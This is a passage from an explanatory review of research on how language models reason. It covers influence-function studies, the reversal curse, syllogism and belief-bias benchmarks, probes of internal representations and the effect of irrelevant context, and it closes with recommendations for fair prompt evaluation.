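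A model can use both retrieval and procedure to answer the same question. It might recall the formula for a slope and the fact that 47 − 28 is 19, but still have to combine them to answer a question it has never seen. In the experiments on knights and knaves, memorisation and success on new puzzles also rose together. Ruis and colleagues accept that models sometimes retrieve whole answers. They claim only that reasoning by procedure is possible, and their evidence supports this for easy mathematics. They chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time and avoided any that involved fractions. Each problem needed one familiar method, so the study doesn't show whether a model can work out which method an unfamiliar problem needs.

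### What the code was doing

Ruis and colleagues found that code and technical discussions were unusually influential for reasoning. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied about 50 times its expected share of the top 50 documents for the smaller model and 62 times for the larger. Further down the ranking, other sources of code supplied about twice their expected share for reasoning questions and half their expected share for factual questions.

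Code clearly affects how these models write about mathematics, but these rankings can't show that it improves their reasoning. The same sources were also over-represented at the bottom of the ranking, among documents that made the answers less likely, and they were over-represented even for the questions that gave the answer away. Training experiments are better evidence, and Ruis and colleagues cite one that found a benefit from code.

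### Removing the influential documents

Influence scores are estimates, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common ways to check them. One is to retrain models on random subsets of the training data and see whether the scores predict the retrained models' outputs. The other is to see whether the scores identify documents already known to support an answer.

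Ruis and colleagues ran a related test on a small scale. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 8,000 reading questions, some of which required counting or arithmetic. They then removed some of the training examples, fine-tuned the original model again and measured its accuracy:

| Examples removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by gradient similarity | Chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
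| 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |

Removing influential examples hurt the model far more than removing random ones, so the scores identified examples that mattered. Gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, identified them almost as well. The researchers did not repeat the test on pretraining data because it would have taken an enormous amount of compute, so the test doesn't directly confirm their rankings of pretraining documents.

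*DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar success with facts. The training data contained deliberate errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name made the model repeat the errors less often than retraining without examples chosen by simpler methods.

However, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of deleting or reweighting data.

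*Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a document may rank highly because of some other feature that tends to accompany the relevant one. For the slope questions, Ruis and colleagues read the top documents and confirmed that many explained how to calculate a slope. But those documents also contain pairs of coordinates and short numbered steps, and either could have produced the high scores. Retraining a model without the explanations, but with similar documents about other calculations, would help to show whether the explanations or these other features were responsible.

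Both studies also leave out everything the models learned after pretraining. This omission matters more for recent systems, which developers often train with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Such a system could have learned a procedure in pretraining and then learned when to use it during this later training.

### Teaching procedures without facts

Other experiments avoid these estimates by changing the training data from the start. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains models on abstract sequences produced by simple algorithms before they see ordinary text. The models then learn faster and do better on natural language, code and informal mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that different kinds of sequence improve different skills in algorithmic tasks.

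The abstract sequences contain no facts about the world and no worked answers to the later questions, so retrieval can't explain the gains. The models may have learned reusable operations, or the early training may have left their weights in a better state for further learning. The link between particular sequences and particular skills favours the first explanation, at least for the algorithmic tasks.

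## How much does the prompt change the result?

Several of the failures described so far disappeared when researchers put the relevant fact in the prompt or let the model write out its steps. How we should interpret the original failure depends on what the new prompt added.

### Three things a prompt can do

A prompt can supply a fact that the model lacks or can't retrieve. If the model then answers correctly, it could already draw the conclusion and only needed the fact.

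A prompt can also let the model work through intermediate steps, by asking for a chain of thought or allowing more reasoning before the answer. If the model then succeeds, this suggests that it had the facts and rules it needed but couldn't retrieve or combine them without those steps.

Finally, a prompt can bring out something the model already represents, for instance by rewording the question or showing what kind of answer is expected. If that is all the new prompt did, the earlier test underestimated the model.

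Many prompts do more than one of these things. Worked examples show the format of an answer, but they may also demonstrate a method. A multiple-choice question shows what kind of answer is wanted and also puts the correct answer in the prompt.

### Naming the parent and naming the child

The best-known test of reversal on real facts shows how much the result depends on the details of the prompt. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time. This gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they named the parent in each pair and asked for the child, GPT-4 answered correctly 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name.

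The two percentages come from different sets of questions. The researchers asked for the child only when GPT-4 had already named the parent, so on those pairs GPT-4 scored 100% when naming the parent and 33% when naming the child. But selecting the pairs this way favours the first direction, since some of GPT-4's correct answers there may have been lucky.

The scoring was generous. The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a single correct answer as a success. If a model has probability p of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of success is:

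1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that is right on 4% of tries would therefore succeed on about a third of the questions. GPT-4 may have done much better than that on single tries, because the paper also gives a score of 28% for naming the child. It doesn't explain how the two figures are related.

Berglund and colleagues warn that a slightly different prompt could raise the score. They also call their conclusions tentative, because they didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained. They suspect that the data seldom put the parent first. Few people write about Mary Lee Pfeiffer except in connection with her son.

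*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 13 newer models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing detail. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They then asked the models about each fact in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They asked each question eight times and required more than half of the clear answers to be right.

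Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning raised recall by 12 points in the original direction and 19 in reverse, which narrowed the gap to about 2 points. Without reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse than in the original direction.

These results show that a model's failure to answer is poor evidence that it never stored the fact. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models with built-in reasoning had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. This difference would be hard to explain if reasoning only gave the models more chances to guess. The results don't show that models have improved from 33% to 74%, because the facts and the scoring rules were different. Many of the Wikipedia facts also probably appear in both orders somewhere in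 the training data.

Calderon and colleagues also compared wording close to Wikipedia's with more natural wording, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. But these tests compared overall distributions of scores, so they could miss changes in individual answers. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrases can change many individual answers while total accuracy stays the same.

### When the answer is among the options

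When Calderon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder than the forward direction for any model, and it was easier for nine. They conclude that models learn the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. However, a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can recall where Oasis first played and compare that with the question, so it needs the fact in only one direction.

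An earlier experiment suggests that models do work this way. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities and asked about them with and without four options. The table gives the range of scores across the six models:

| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
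| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

Adding four answer options made the models much more accurate when training had put the name before the description. For Llama 3 8B, one score rose from 3% to 78%. When training had put the description first, adding options lowered accuracy to about the 25% expected from guessing, even on questions the models could answer without them. One of Llama 3 8B's scores fell from 86% to 31%.

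To find out why, the researchers asked four of the models to write the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. These facts began with a name between 71% and 100% of the time, even when the question gave only a description. A model trained on facts that put the name first can recall the description for each name in the options and pick the match. A model trained on facts that put the description first also starts from the names, but it never learned to get from a name to a description. For example, Llama 2 13B had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but when given four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

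Lin and colleagues argue that the successes show that models can grasp that a name and a description refer to the same person. Simple association between the two probably doesn't explain them, because names and descriptions appeared together in both kinds of training text. But Lin and colleagues' account of how the models choose an answer gives more support to the view that models fail at reversal because they have trouble retrieving the name, which the list provides. That view also fits evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues that models store the two directions separately, even after training that lets them answer both.

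### Prompting and fine-tuning on syllogisms

In a syllogism, the prompt supplies all the facts, so retrieval matters less. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, gave models two premises and nine options, one of which was "Nothing follows". There are 64 forms of premises, and 27 of them have a valid conclusion if every class has members. The researchers compared a request to reason step by step, five solved examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on syllogisms made of nonsense words. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

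| Method | Valid, believable conclusion | Valid, unbelievable conclusion | Nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step request | 71% | 53% | 1% |
| Examples of other forms | 68% | 63% | 2% |
| Examples of the same form | 77% | 73% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning | 95% | 99% | 97% |

Examples narrowed the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions from 18 points to about 4, but barely helped with premises from which nothing follows. The model rarely answered "Nothing follows" even after five examples in which that was correct. In the step-by-step condition, 83% of its mistakes on these problems matched a rule of thumb known from human psychology, which is to pick a conclusion with the same quantifiers as the premises. This rule always produces a conclusion, which may explain why the model so rarely answered "Nothing follows".

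The failure of the examples doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability. A version of Llama 3 8B with general training in following instructions chose "Nothing follows" correctly 30% of the time with no examples. Five examples may be too few to overcome a strong tendency.

The success of fine-tuning also doesn't prove that the model learned logic. The training data covered all 64 forms, and this test changed only the words, so the model could have memorised an answer for each form. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 99% with two premises to 94% with three and 85% with four, though 85% was still far better than the 50% the model scored on four premises when prompted with examples of the same form instead. Bertolazzi and colleagues say they can't rule out a more sophisticated kind of pattern matching.

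The scoring also missed contradictions, because an answer counted as correct if it contained at least one correct conclusion. After fine-tuning, the much smaller Pythia 1.4B scored 93%, but 74% of its answers contradicted themselves. Most of these gave a conclusion and added that nothing follows.

All of these models are now old. GPT-5 followed modern logic on every syllogism in Zang and colleagues' test.

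### Premises the model knows to be false

A valid argument can have an absurd conclusion, as in "All pigs are birds, and all birds have wings, so all pigs have wings." *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) introduces CounterLogic, a benchmark that measures how much such conflicts between validity and prior knowledge affect reasoning. It contains 1,800 problems in nine logical forms, with validity and believability balanced independently. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on it and five other datasets.

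Accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with what the models had learned in training and 58% when it didn't, although the researchers had prompted them to rely only on the premises. Adding more steps did not widen the gap. It was small for simple affirmative arguments but exceeded 30 percentage points for some forms with negation, such as "A or B; not A; therefore B".

The researchers then tried a remedy called Flag & Reason. They first asked the model whether a statement from the problem was true in the real world, and only then gave it the problem. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. When they put both requests in a single prompt, the benefit disappeared.

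The extra question gives the model no new premise and no part of the proof, so the improvement suggests that the model could already make some of the inferences it had been getting wrong. Joishy and colleagues think the question helps the model separate what it believes from what follows from the premises. The models' written reasoning gives this some support, since it relied less on recalling facts and more on planning and working through the problem after the extra question. But the remedy worked only partly, and it helped less on longer, story-like problems. A user would also have to suspect a conflict before thinking to ask the question.

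The higher scores on believable problems are weaker evidence of logical reasoning than they seem. When the arguments are valid, a model could get every believable problem right by ignoring the premises and accepting any conclusion that sounds true.

### When the answer is inside the model but not in its reply

Prompting can only hint at what a model represents, so *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models' answers with their internal activity. It tested six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In one task, the models judged whether negated statements were true. For example, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true because Bokaro is in India. The task used 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement.

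Laubrock measured the log-odds of "True" against "False" and calculated how well they separated the two kinds of statement:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Here AUC, the measure that Ghosh and colleagues used for artificial languages, compares true statements with false ones. The function z converts it into standard deviations on a bell curve, so a model at the chance level of 50% has a d′ of 0. The next table converts his results back to AUC:

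| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 71% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 27% | about 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | about 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | about 100% | about 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B | about 100% | over 99% |

Before post-training, Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, separated true from false statements almost perfectly in all six models. The low scores of the two Gemma models are less reliable, because before post-training they gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

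Laubrock concludes that the models represented the truth of the statements but that some failed to use it in their answers. The probe's score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because every statement in the set contains "not" and is therefore true exactly when the city isn't in the country. If a model ignored the "not" and represented only whether Bokaro is in China, a probe trained on these statements could still score perfectly by learning to reverse that signal.

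Another of Laubrock's tests suggests that this happened in OLMo 2 and Apertus. He trained a probe on ordinary statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones. Before post-training, the probe tended to label true negated statements false and false ones true, as one would expect if the models' representation of truth ignored the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe tended to label them correctly. The training therefore changed more than how the models reported an answer they already had.

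The location of the change supports the same conclusion for OLMo 2. Laubrock copied internal activity from the fine-tuned model into the original one. In a middle layer, copying only the activity at the words of the statement produced 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement itself. In Apertus, the improvement came mainly from activity after the statement, where the model prepares its reply, so Apertus is the better example of a model that wrongly uses the information it represents.

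In another task, the models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The probes did well, while the models' answers were often near or below chance. But a classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the probes may have detected little more than vocabulary. The models' answers could also depend heavily on the prompt. Before post-training, OLMo 2 labelled 89% of short chat messages AI-written when the prompt listed the two options in one order, and none when the order was reversed.

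Laubrock then fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, mixed with ordinary conversations. The model became much better at identifying AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but worse than chance at identifying it in chat messages, where the features that marked AI writing in the news didn't mark it in the same way. Training can help a model use information it already has and still teach it a rule that fails on another kind of text.

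### Irrelevant text shortens reasoning

Even text that has nothing to do with the question can change the result. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first alone and then after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays:

| Model | Correct, problem alone | Correct, after Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
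| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

Models also reasoned more briefly in most cases when the problem followed another problem in a conversation. Gemini 3 Flash shortened its reasoning the most, by 74% on a set of science questions, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. Much of the reasoning that models leave out is therefore unnecessary. In tests on two of the models, accuracy fell mainly on the harder problems.

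The Shakespeare text didn't seem to confuse the models. At most, they produced a brief remark that it was irrelevant. With it in the prompt, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but the reasoning after that answer, where a model would check its work, was 36% shorter.

To rule out differences in the reasoning itself, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished pieces of reasoning and let the model continue. The model stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained no irrelevant text, and 46% of the time when it contained 16,000 tokens of it. Prompts and fine-tuning intended to prevent the effect helped only a little.

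A model's score on isolated problems may overstate how well it reasons late in a long conversation. The weaker performance here comes from reduced effort, since the same model can solve more of the problems when each is given alone.

### Hidden competence or shallow competence?

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. These results could mean that a better prompt reveals a competence the first test missed. They could also mean that the model's ability is shallow, because it depends so much on wording, and that the better prompt just happens to suit it.

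If a prompt reveals a real competence, it should help only where the model has the necessary knowledge, and it should keep helping when the questions change. Calderon and colleagues' results fit the first prediction fairly well, because reasoning mainly recovered facts that the models had stored. If the competence is shallow, a prompt that helps with one kind of material should fail or do harm with another, as happened when Lin and colleagues added options and when Laubrock trained OLMo 2 to recognise AI-written news.

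The evidence for hidden competence is strongest for the recall of single facts. It is weak for reversal, where the prompts that work usually supply the missing name or let the model search for it. In logic, the models seem to have usable rules, but the believability of the conclusion and the wording of the question interfere. This interference alone doesn't show that a model can't reason, because people also judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. In the experiments that Bertolazzi and colleagues cite, people solved only about 45% of valid syllogisms.

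The choice of prompt should depend on the purpose of the test. Testing whether a model could ever do something dangerous requires the most effective prompt available. A business that relies on a model needs to know how well the model performs with the prompts customers will write, including poorly written ones.

### What to decide before the test

Trying many prompts and reporting the best one can make a useless prompt look effective. Suppose a model guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions. Its expected score is 50%, but if a researcher tries 20 prompts and the guesses are independent each time, the best score will be about 59% on average. A fair comparison would therefore settle several things in advance:

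- **Prompts.** The researcher should choose them using one set of questions and test them on another, with several wordings and every order of the options, and report the average and the worst result as well as the best.
- **Attempts and scoring.** One success in ten tries and a majority of eight tries measure different things. The rules should also cover abstentions and answers that contradict themselves.
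- **Known facts.** A separate test should establish which facts the model has stored, so that failures of memory don't count as failures of inference.
- **Added information.** If the new prompt contains options, hints or examples, another prompt of similar length and format should leave out the useful part. For Flag & Reason, the first question could be about an unrelated subject.
- **Reasoning and context.** The reasoning effort, the limit on length and any surrounding text should be the same in every condition, unless the test is about one of them. Reasoning effort alone made a large difference to GPT-5.4-mini on CRTBench.
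- **New material.** Some of the test questions should use logical forms or kinds of text that appear in neither the examples nor the fine-tuning data.
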